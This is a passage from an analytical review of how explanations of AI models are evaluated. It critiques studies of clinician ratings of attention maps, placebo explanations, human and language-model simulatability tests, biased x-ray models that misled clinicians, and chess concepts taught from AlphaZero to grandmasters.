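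Carvallo and colleagues had many abstracts and few raters, while Hou and Wang had more raters and very few examples. For an average score, both shortages appear in one formula. If $R$ raters all judge a method on the same $P$ patients, the variance of its average is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{RP},$$

where $\sigma_r^2$ comes from differences between raters, $\sigma_p^2$ from differences between patients and $\sigma_e^2$ from everything else. With $P=1$, the middle term stays at its full size even with 3,000 clinicians. The tiny probability of 0.0001 therefore applies to that one attention example. It doesn't show how clinicians would rank attention maps in general.

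Rotating the patients would have cost nothing. Thirty-two clinicians divide into four groups of eight, and with patients A to D the plan would be:

| Group | Rationale | LIME | Attention | Similar patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 | D | A | B | C |

Under this plan, each method is paired with each patient eight times, so a difficult note puts all four methods at the same disadvantage. Four patients is still a small sample, but if attention did clearly worse than the other methods, one unlucky pairing of method and patient couldn't be the reason.

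### Seven radiologists and an accurate model

Medical imaging offers a useful comparison because researchers in one study both collected opinions and ran a deletion test. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) built a model that detects a group of muscle disorders in MRI scans. It combines a network that processes the whole image with one that processes small patches. An attention gate gives each location a learned coefficient that strengthens or weakens the local features there, and the team displays the result as a heat map. The model's accuracy was about 95%.

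Seven radiologists, mostly residents and clinical researchers, reviewed the attention maps for five scans. These were the only scans on which a senior radiologist had outlined the diseased area, so the team couldn't have picked them to make the maps look good. Between 6% and 80% of the highlighting fell inside the outline, depending on the scan.

None of the seven clinicians agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. They called the maps "too generic" and objected to highlights outside the region of interest, although a few found individual maps fairly useful. Asked about trust, five chose "I distrust the model" and the other two reported a tendency to distrust it, even though the model was accurate. It isn't clear whether they distrusted the model itself or its interpretability, because the answers on the scale refer to the model, but Abbaspour Onari and colleagues also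 describe the question as one about trust in its interpretability.

For the deletion test, the team blurred each image step by step, once starting with the most highlighted regions and once with the least highlighted. If the map ranks regions correctly, the first order should lower the predicted probability sooner. The score is the average gap between the two curves,

$$\mathrm{DS}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(q_i^{\text{least first}}-q_i^{\text{most first}}\bigr),$$

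where $q_i$ is the predicted probability after step $i$. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the order made no difference. The average was 0.0024.

Single images varied widely around that average, from about −0.8 to +0.7. Blurring the highlighted regions mattered a great deal in some scans, while in others the least highlighted regions mattered more. Maps this inconsistent aren't much use to a radiologist who can't tell which ones are right. Part of the spread may come from the blurring itself, because blurred scans are unfamiliar input. Another possible explanation is that the gate isn't the only route to the diagnosis. The final classifier receives the outputs of the two image networks as well as the gated features, an arrangement similar to the sheep model's direct path.

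The radiologists' opinions and the deletion test agree here, but they are separate pieces of evidence, because the test score would still have been 0.0024 if the radiologists had liked the maps.

In a comparison more favourable to the maps, Abbaspour Onari and colleagues asked the seven radiologists to outline the diseased areas themselves. On one of two measures, the maps matched the senior radiologist's outlines better than five of the seven did. But this measure penalises anyone who marks only a small area. One radiologist scored 0.97 for staying inside the reference outline and 0.25 on this measure. Agreement with a senior radiologist is also a form of plausibility, so it can't support the team's suggestion that the attention mechanism highlighted the most important pixel faithfully.

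Clinicians rarely judge explanations this harshly. A systematic review of 51 studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, counted 22 explicit assessments of whether clinicians found explanations useful in practice. Twenty were positive and none was wholly negative. The reviewers infer that clinicians consistently value explanations when researchers measure their usefulness rigorously. I am less sure, because the results would look similar if clinicians welcomed almost any explanation, and fewer than half of the studies assessed usefulness at all.

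### What designers can learn from ratings

*Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for medical AI, separates plausibility from fidelity, its term for faithfulness. It adds clinical relevance, meaning that the explanation addresses what matters for the task. Clinicians are well placed to judge plausibility and relevance, but they can't judge fidelity just by looking at an explanation.

Within those limits, ratings are the right way to learn how experts react to a display. If bars under the words irritate the experts who have to read them, that is a good reason to drop the bars, and analyzing the weights would not have revealed it. Ratings and comments can also show whether a display suits the work. One doctor surveyed in *Visual explanations for polyp detection* pointed out that there is no time to check an explanation during a colonoscopy, which matters more in that setting than any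 average score.

Dislike is much harder to interpret as evidence about faithfulness. The imaginary mortality model relies on the hospital's template, so a faithful map would shade the template's standard phrases, and clinicians would complain that the highlights were irrelevant. Their complaint would be medically correct even though the map accurately showed what the model used. The 21 complaints in Hou and Wang's survey are equally compatible with a faithful map of a model that uses odd cues and an unfaithful map of a model that uses sensible ones.

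Deleting the phrases that clinicians object to and rerunning the model would help show whether the model or the map is at fault. If the predicted risk changes, the clinicians have probably found a fault in the model, and the map they disliked was more useful than a polished rationale would have been. If the predicted risk stays the same, the map is more likely to be at fault, unless the note repeats the same information elsewhere.

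### Random highlights as a placebo

People may approve of an explanation simply because they were given one. A "placebic" explanation looks like an explanation but doesn't improve understanding. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) cites early evidence that placebic explanations can satisfy users about as well as informative ones, and argues that new methods should have to outperform placebic explanations instead of no explanation. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) makes this comparison in a study on when to start claiming US Social Security benefits, in which separate groups received no explanations, placebic ones or ones they could act on.

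Random highlighting is the natural placebo for highlighted text. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowd workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with 80 people in each condition. The workers were given predictions from a classifier with 87% accuracy, and in some conditions its ten most heavily weighted words appeared in shades of blue. The classifier was linear, meaning it adds up one fixed weight per word, so these highlights accurately showed the words it weighted most. Trust in the predictions still rose significantly when Lai and Tan highlighted the same number of words at random.

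That result came from crowd workers on a task where people do little better than chance unaided, so experts may be harder to impress. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) used random heat maps as a similar control when people guessed a person's age from a photograph.

Written explanations may have the same effect. Lukassen and colleagues had language models explain forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. The explanations raised the judges' confidence. Using a placebo control with explanations from other cases, the researchers attributed the rise to the presence of text rather than its content. The judges were also language models, so the experiment only hints at how people might react.

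A random control would be easy to add to the study by Carvallo and colleagues. The software could shuffle the attention weights among the words of each abstract, which would keep the amount of shading the same but put it in the wrong places. The plain-text condition can't serve as this control because it has no highlights to rate. If shuffled highlights also averaged around 2, the ratings would reflect what experts think of shading in general. If they averaged 1.2, the experts must have found something sensible in the real highlights, and the low scores would look less damning.

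Such a study would need more raters. Suppose each expert scores both versions many times, and the gap between an expert's average scores for real and shuffled highlights has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across experts. A test at the usual 5% level would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of about 0.8 points with five experts, or about 0.26 points with 32.

Higher ratings than the placebo would still only be evidence that a map is plausible. In the control room, a map that shades "holiday" would easily get higher ratings than a shuffled map that shades "is", even though the forecaster ignores both words. To test whether ratings depend on what the model did, researchers would have to compare maps that look equally sensible but differ in faithfulness. One way is to use Wiegreffe and Pinter's rival models, which make nearly the same predictions as the originals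 with different attention weights. If experts rate a rival's map as highly as the original's when both appear beside the original's prediction, their ratings don't depend on which model produced the map.

### When the text is all the model has

In the two studies with text, the abstract or the admission note was the model's only input, rather than guidance alongside other data. Predictions for two patients could differ only if their notes differed, so claim 2, that the output depends on the text, was hardly in doubt. The open question was which words mattered. The holiday forecaster also receives 168 hourly readings, so we first need to know whether the sentence affects the forecast at all, and ratings of its highlights don't test this.

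Unlike a load planner, the experts could also read everything the model had read and form their own view of the answer. A planner who reads "Tomorrow is a public holiday" can't work out tomorrow's demand from that sentence. She needs to know how far it moved the forecast from what the numbers alone would have given, and attention weights that add up to 1 across its five words don't show that.

Text length probably affects ratings too. Highlights can save reading time in a long admission note, but they can also fall on any of hundreds of irrelevant words. They save no time in a five-word sentence, where almost any highlighted word looks relevant, such as "public" or "holiday". Experts may therefore rate highlights on short guidance text higher than these clinicians did, for reasons unrelated to the model. The studies' findings about legibility should apply better to guidance text, because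 dark shading and small bars are about as easy to read in either setting.

A rating study of a language-conditioned model could mix in forecasts from a version with its text pathway disconnected, while still displaying the attention map. If experts rated both versions equally helpful, that would show their ratings can't detect when a model ignores its text.

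## Can people predict the model after seeing its explanation?

Clinicians may find a highlight helpful and still be unable to tell what the model would predict for the next patient. Researchers can test this ability, called simulatability, by hiding the model's output and asking people to guess it. Simulatability is part of claim 6, that the display lets experts predict, correct or learn something.

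In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. Doshi-Velez and Kim described counterfactual simulation as a task in which people find a change to the input that would produce a different output. In the counterfactual tests below, the experimenter instead specifies the change and people predict the new output, which makes their answers easier to score. For example, an experimenter might show people the forecast for "Tomorrow is a public holiday" and ask how it would change if the sentence said "an ordinary working day" instead.

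### Why 82% can mean very little

Suppose a model forecasts a rise in 80 of 100 cases and a fall in the other 20. Someone who knows nothing about the model and always guesses "rise" scores 80%. If people with attention maps score 82%, they have beaten that guess by two points. Experimenters therefore also need predictions from people who see the same cases without the maps, and the result that matters is

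$$\text{gain}=\text{accuracy with explanations}-\text{accuracy without}.$$

If people without maps score 81%, the gain is one point. With 500 independent predictions in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

Unbalanced cases can also hide learning. One person might get all 80 rises and 2 of the 20 falls right, and another might get 71 rises and 11 falls right. Both score 82%, but only the second has a useful idea of when the model forecasts a fall. On a test with equal numbers of rises and falls, they would score 55% and about 72%.

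### Explanations that give the answer away

Answer leakage occurs when an explanation gives away the prediction that participants are asked to guess. For example, if the software displays "Demand will fall because tomorrow is a holiday" and the experimenter then asks whether the model forecasts a fall, every participant can answer correctly by reading the sentence, whether or not the model used it.

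Deleting the word "fall" from an explanation doesn't always stop it from giving away the model's prediction. An attention map could happen to shade the first word when the model predicts a rise and the last word when it predicts a fall. People who learn the correct answer after each guess would soon notice the pattern, and their scores would go up even if they knew nothing about how the model uses the words.

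Counterfactual simulation makes leakage less likely because the explanation describes one case and the question is about another. But the explanation can still contain the answer for the other case, as happened in one of the experiments below.

### Guessing what a model will say about a picture

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) reports the older experiment closest to language-conditioned prediction. The model answered written questions about photographs, so its output depended on the question. It attended to both the image and the words of the question, and chose from 1,000 possible answers.

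The team recruited 280 crowd workers, who each judged 100 photographs. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. In some conditions, workers saw the model's actual result after each of the first 50 guesses. The last 50 guesses counted as the test.

| Accuracy | Will the model be right? | What will it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing "correct", or the model's commonest answer | 58.3% | 13.4% |
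| Guessing the commonest answer to each question | – | 31.4% |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People after 50 cases with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

Feedback helped a lot. Workers learned, for example, that the model nearly always answered "no" to "Is it raining?" and that it was bad at counting people.

The team also tested three kinds of explanation: attention maps over the image and the question, Grad-CAM heat maps, and a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers. They left the answers' names off the chart because the names would have revealed the result. None of the three made a statistically significant difference, with or without feedback. The team could have missed a small benefit, since the workers were spread over two tasks and several conditions. While piloting the study, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found it easy to see patterns in the explanations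 that weren't there.

The study's main weakness as a test of guidance text is that each worker saw the same question with all 100 photographs, so nobody had to predict how the model would answer a different question. Such predictions would have been worth testing because the model often answered from only the first few words. Someone who understood this would expect "What color is the umbrella?" and "What color is the car?" to get the same answer.

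Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran forward and counterfactual tests with people, using text and tabular data. They designed the tests to isolate the effect of explanations on people's scores. They compared five approaches: LIME, which came second in the survey of intensive-care clinicians; Anchor, which gives a rule that is nearly always enough to determine the prediction; a method based on the model's decision boundary; a model that compares each case with typical examples; and a combination of all four.

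They found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped people predict a model that classified tabular data, and the typical examples helped in counterfactual tests. They found no clear benefit for LIME on text, which is the case closest to highlighted guidance text. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped, so a rating study can't replace a simulation test.

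### Operators who predicted the process instead of the model

In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried forward simulation with 14 control-room operators, eight from copper mining and six from paper-pulp production. A transformer used sensor data to predict a key value of each process, such as pulp quality. The operators' dashboard showed each sensor's importance to the prediction and the model's attention to each past time step.

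The team used a piece of paper to cover a forecast the operator had not seen, leaving the explanations visible. The operator pointed to where the line would go and said how far it would rise or fall. Only 4 of the 13 operators in the published count used the explanations to make their predictions. The count includes seven pulp operators, but only six took part, so the split between the two plants may be wrong. The others read the sensors they check every day and worked out where the process was heading.

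This strategy can produce a high score without any knowledge of the model. Suppose the model gets the direction of change right 90% of the time, the operator does too, and their errors are independent. They will agree in

$$0.9\times 0.9+0.1\times 0.1=82\%$$

of cases. If the experimenter makes sure that the model is wrong in half of the test cases, the operator's agreement with it drops to 50%. Brorsson and colleagues recommend balancing the cases in this way, and credit the idea to Hase and Bansal.

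The dashboard study has no published accuracy figures and had no condition without explanations, so it doesn't show whether the dashboard helped anyone predict the forecast. It does show why researchers should watch how people reach their predictions, because participants' thinking aloud and answers to follow-up questions were more informative than a score would have been. For example, all eight mining operators had trouble finding the information they needed, and the researchers learned only after several questions that the dashboard was missing sensors the operators normally rely on.

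### More confident, hardly more accurate

Much recent work tests explanations that a language model writes about its own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) reports a counterfactual test with yes/no questions. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no. Participants then had to predict what it would answer if the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

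The 28 participants were students, most of whom used language models often. They first made their predictions without an explanation, then saw the same items again with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

There were 100 questions for each of seven kinds of change, so the gain amounts to about 15 more correct predictions in 700. Even if all the predictions were independent, that would be less than one standard error. The abstract's claim that explanations consistently improved people's accuracy is therefore too strong. Confidence rose much more, though some of that rise may come from seeing every item twice. A control group that repeated the items without explanations would have shown how much.

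Accuracy was lowest where the new question changed a condition, as in the Oscars example. It rose from 36% to 40% on these questions, still worse than tossing a coin. GPT-4 explained its first answer by describing why real Oscars are unsuitable, which didn't tell participants what it would do with modified ones. Hong and Roth also describe participants who dropped a correct prediction because the explanation contained a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

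### Language models as substitutes for people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers now have a language model make the predictions. *XForecast* (Aksu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), for example, proposes two simulatability scores for written explanations of time-series forecasts, both of which use a language model in place of a human reader.

Hong and Roth also gave their January test to two such judges. The average gain from explanations was about 31 percentage points for the weaker judge (GPT-3.5) and 15 for the stronger one (GPT-4.1), compared with two for people. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because people had to choose yes or no, while the judges could decline to guess and be marked wrong.

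In one condition, where GPT-4 wrote both the step-by-step explanations and the changed questions, the weaker judge had these results:

| Weaker judge | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Made a guess | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Right when it guessed | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| Right overall | 47.6% | 80.7% |

Overall accuracy rose by 33 points, but accuracy in the cases where the judge made a guess rose by only 4. If the judge had tossed a coin each time it declined to guess, overall accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, which is about half the gain.

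The weaker judge's predictions also matched the participants' in only about 60% of cases, with or without explanations, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. This agreement is too low to use the judge to estimate how much an explanation would help people.

### Rationales that also work for the wrong model

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026), by the same researchers, compared several kinds of explanation using only models as judges. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions.

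Some explanations came from an attribution method, which removes parts of the passage and measures how the answer changes. The researchers put the result into words by naming the most important word or quoting the most important sentence. They also had another language model rewrite the evidence more fluently. The remaining explanations were rationales that the models wrote themselves, either after the answer or as step-by-step reasoning before it.

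| Gain in exactly correct predictions (points) | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Rewritten evidence | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Rationale after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step rationale | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

The important sentence helped more than a random one, which gave a gain of only 4.5 points for Llama, so the attribution method did find something relevant. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the judge making the prediction. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge instead, the gain from the important sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9.

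The step-by-step rationales gave the largest gains with both judges, but they also helped when they came from a different model than the one being predicted. Llama's rationales raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. Because Llama's rationales can't describe what happened inside the other models, about three-quarters of the 24.0-point gain must come from information about the passage or the task. Only the rest can reflect anything specific to Llama.

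The judge may not have seen the passage. The formal description of the method includes the passage in the judge's input, but the published prompts contain only the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. If the prompts are complete, any explanation that quotes or summarises the passage gives the judge facts it needs to answer the second question.

In one published example that fits this reading, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the judge predicted that the model would answer 1890. The rationale stated that the passage mentions only an Office of *Western* Medicine, and the judge then correctly predicted that the model would call the question unanswerable. So the rationale gave the judge the answer. A fairer comparison would give the judge the passage both with and without the explanation.

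### Simulators that do the task themselves

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) reports that language models used as judges often score high with no information about the model they are supposed to predict. The judges predicted the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's occupation from a biography. The classifiers were wrong in exactly half of the test cases, so a judge that always gave the correct class would score 50%.

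With only a description of the task and the names of the classes, judges scored above 70% on several datasets. Reaching 70% requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's errors, which judges could presumably do because they and the classifier find the same texts confusing. Adding explanations usually changed the scores only a little. For one set of occupations, two methods had the same average score, 71.2%, although one described dentists with words like "teeth" and "dentistry" and the other with "scholarship" and "professor".

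Poché and colleagues think the judges mostly solve the classification task themselves. The control-room operators took the same shortcut when they predicted the process. Explanations made the clearest difference on a task that is harder to solve directly, classifying similar emotions such as anger and annoyance.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" keeps a judge from answering from general knowledge, but it rewards explanations that leak the class names. The team tested an "explanation" that only named the predicted class, for example "surgeon". It beat all the real explanation methods, although it reveals what Class 0 means but not how the classifier works.

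These judges had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering. Larger models might follow explanations better, but they also have more knowledge of the tasks, so they could need the explanations even less. Poché and colleagues recommend using several judges, adding more cases that the classifier gets wrong, choosing new or hard tasks, and always testing an explanation that only leaks the label.

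### A gain doesn't prove faithfulness, and no gain doesn't disprove it

Llama's rationales helped predict Mistral's outputs, although they couldn't be faithful to Mistral. An unfaithful explanation can also help predict the control-room forecaster, which makes the same cut for any sentence and no cut when the text field is empty. This can happen in a test that has ten days with the sentence "Tomorrow is a public holiday" and ten days with no text.

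A trainee who doesn't know what the text field does predicts a normal curve every time and is right on 10 of 20 days. A second trainee first reads a false explanation, "The model lowers the forecast when the sentence mentions a holiday," and is right on all 20 days, a gain of 50 percentage points.

Now add ten days with the sentence "Tomorrow is an ordinary working day". Both trainees predict a normal curve and are wrong every time, so the gain on these days is zero. A third trainee who reads "The model lowers the forecast whenever there is a sentence" would get all 30 days right. Only the days with the new sentence distinguish the true explanation from the false one.

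*ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses test questions that differ systematically from the examples, because a predictor could otherwise do well by interpolating between known answers. This design favours explanations that capture how the model reasons.

People's failure to predict a model is equally weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, because they may be unable to use a faithful one. A printout of all the weights in a neural network is perfectly faithful, but nobody could predict a forecast from it. In the control-room study, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) report in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that most operators didn't understand even a simple grid of sensor importances at first glance. Operators who knew less about AI often thought an important sensor was a cause of the predicted change, and were puzzled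 that past pulp quality was important for forecasting pulp quality. The researchers didn't test whether the importance scores were faithful, so this shows only that the display was hard to use.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues found similar evidence with the photographs. They trained a small network to predict the model's failures from the question and the image, and it was right 65% of the time. When they replaced the image features with Grad-CAM heat maps, accuracy rose to 73%. The heat maps contained information about when the model would fail, but people who saw them did no better than people who didn't. The network learned from far more examples than the 50 that workers got.

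An explanation can also contain too little information to be useful. The attribution method in the June comparison finds the most important word by intervention, so there is more reason to think it is faithful than there is for an attention map. But learning that the most important word was "Arthur" did not help the judge with the next question.

### Asking what a different sentence would do

For a language-conditioned model, the most useful simulation test changes the guidance text and keeps the other data fixed. A load planner can usually make a fair guess at the model's forecast for tomorrow from the past week's readings and her own experience. If the experimenter shows her the same week twice with different sentences, the readings can't explain any difference between the two forecasts, so she has to know how the model uses the text.

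She could still rely on her own understanding of the sentence, which works well if the model also responds to its meaning. The experimenter therefore needs sentences that would affect different kinds of model differently. The table shows what three possible forecasters would do for the same week.

| Sentence | Understands the sentence | Reacts to the word "holiday" | Reacts to any sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
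| Tomorrow is a public holiday. | Cut | Cut | Cut |
| Tomorrow is an ordinary working day. | No cut | No cut | Cut |
| Tomorrow is not a public holiday. | No cut | Cut | Cut |
| All offices and factories are closed tomorrow. | Cut | No cut | Cut |

The first sentence is the only one that staff normally type, and it doesn't distinguish the three forecasters. Suppose the real model is the one in the last column. A planner who assumes that the model understands language predicts its response correctly for one of the other three sentences. If an attention map with dark shading on "holiday" persuades her that the model reacts to that word, she also gets one right, so the map would have changed her mind without improving her predictions.

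For robot models, the accuracy of people's predictions can depend heavily on which instructions are tested. Someone who always predicted that π0.5 would follow its instructions would nearly always be right on the standard LIBERO tasks, but usually wrong on the new tasks that Fang and colleagues wrote for the same scenes.

To score people's predictions, researchers need the model's actual output for every changed sentence. Collecting these outputs is already an intervention test of claim 2, that the output depends on the text's content. If the forecasts are the same whatever the sentence, the team knows before recruiting any planners that the model does not use the wording. The user study then tests whether the explanation makes this clear to them.

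None of the user studies described here included such a test. The January experiment came close because it changed the wording of questions, but GPT-4 received only text. A study of guidance text could compare three groups of planners: one with attention maps, one without them, and a third that also has no maps but can first type its own sentences and see how the forecast changes. The third group matters because the crowd workers learned more about their model from 50 cases with feedback than from any of the explanations. If that group predicts the forecasts best, the designers should give planners a text box instead of a map.

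## Do explanations help experts catch errors or learn?

A load planner needs to notice when a forecast is wrong, and she may hope to learn something new about demand. Experts rarely need to predict a model's output for its own sake. Claim 6, that the display lets experts predict, correct or learn something, covers both correcting and learning, but the two need different experiments. To test whether explanations help people correct a model, researchers can plant errors in it and count how often people are misled. To test learning, they can give people problems to solve before and after they see the explanations.

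The two main experiments in this section study a model that reads chest x-rays and a program that plays chess. Neither system takes guidance text, so the experiments aren't evidence about language-conditioned models, but they show how to measure what an expert gains.

### Heatmaps from a biased x-ray model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) trained some of their models to be biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older.

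The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, each read nine vignettes (short case descriptions) about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The first two vignettes had no AI predictions and served as a baseline. The next six included predictions, some from an accurate model and some from a biased one, and the last included advice from a hypothetical colleague. Researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also see heatmaps of the x-ray areas behind each prediction, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

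Jabbour and colleagues meant the biased models' heatmaps to make the bias obvious. The heatmaps highlighted features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia. The researchers expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on those models.

| Change from the 73% baseline (points) | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
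| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The prediction and the heatmap together added 4.4 points, of which the heatmap contributed only 1.5. With the biased model, the heatmap recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy. Healthcare Dive reports that this recovery was 2.3 points and was not statistically significant.

That figure is uncertain, as a rough calculation shows. If three of the six predictions came from the biased model, each group made about 2,000 judgements with it. Even if these were all independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 3 points, and it is probably wider because each clinician contributed several judgements. The heatmaps may have had no effect or recovered half of the loss, but they clearly did not protect clinicians from the biased model.

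Based on the average results, if a quarter of cases came from the biased model, clinicians would lose 0.7 points overall with predictions alone and gain 1.0 with heatmaps. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Without heatmaps, accuracy fell mostly because of lower specificity, the share of absent conditions that clinicians correctly rule out. Clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have, and the heatmaps did little to prevent this. To benefit from a heatmap, a clinician has to see that the highlighted area is irrelevant, conclude that the prediction is unreliable, and disregard it. The accuracy figures don't show which of these steps failed. The heatmap also doesn't explain the fault, since shading over a bone doesn't show that the model is using age or that age is raising its estimate for pneumonia.

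The baseline vignettes came first, so changes from baseline could partly reflect practice or fatigue. Comparing the two groups avoids this problem because both saw the vignettes in the same order. But the study was a web survey, and clinicians may check predictions more carefully for real patients.

### Wrong advice and wrong explanations

Other trials also suggest that wrong advice has a large effect and heatmaps have a small one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists received suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.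 To help people catch errors, an explanation would have to counteract an influence this large.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. When the explanation led them to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31% of the time. If every change turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, the net gain of 0.8 points means that the heatmaps changed only about 2% of decisions.

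Researchers can also put the error in the explanation and leave the prediction unchanged. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) did this in 10 cases. Doctors first chose an insulin dose without help, then saw the model's recommended dose, and finally saw an explanation listing how much each factor contributed to the recommendation. The team had secretly shuffled these contributions among the factors. The shuffled explanations serve as a placebo, like Lai and Tan's random highlights. Better performance with the original explanations would still be weak evidence of faithfulness, because experts had removed any shuffled items that resembled plausible clinical cases. Doctors could therefore reject the rest on medical grounds alone.

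Written explanations can be tested in much the same way. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) randomly assigned 101 physicians to four groups for a set of radiology cases. One group had no help, and the others saw a language model's standard output, a list of possible diagnoses or step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning group should be compared with the standard-output group, because both saw the model's answer. To find out whether the reasoning helps physicians catch errors, researchers would need to separately analyse the cases that the model got wrong.

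### Chess ideas taught to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts can learn from a model that plays chess better than they do. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and plays at a superhuman level. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations.

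Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that a learner can use to solve new problems, and they represent it as a vector $v$ in the space of the network's activations. To find one, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose in a position with worse ones from the same search. With $z_t^+$ for the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen continuation and $z_t^-$ for those of a worse one, they solved

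$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v^\top z_t^+\ \ge\ v^\top z_t^- \quad\text{for all } t\le T .$$

The vector therefore represents something that is more present throughout the chosen continuation. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of its entries keeps most of them at zero. A vector of all zeros would satisfy the printed formula, so the software presumably excludes it with an extra condition. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something.

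The team used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because these were likely to involve complex ideas. The team then filtered the resulting concepts in two ways.

The first filter kept only concepts that another network could learn. This student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

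Schut and colleagues also filtered the concepts for novelty. They measured how well they could reconstruct each vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and kept the vector only if AlphaZero's patterns always worked better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 in every 1,000 passed both filters. Concepts that passed are rare in human games, but grandmasters may still know them and seldom have a chance to use them.

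Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took part in three phases. Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The team assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random and never named the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

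| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

### What four players can show

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That would put the average about 7 standard errors above zero and make chance an extremely unlikely explanation. But the standard error can't be right if it describes the variation between concepts. An average of 0.85 means a net gain of 11 puzzles, and any set of whole-puzzle changes that fits this total and the counts above has a standard error of at least 0.32. The average is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. A sign test, which ignores the size of the changes, gives p = 0.11. The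 gain is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error implies.

Practice is another possible explanation. The players may have become better at this particular test, although world-class players are unlikely to have improved much at chess during the study. After studying a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might notice that the answer is often a quiet move instead of the obvious capture, and look for quiet moves in the next set. That would raise the score without the player learning the specific concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that top players are less susceptible because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas.

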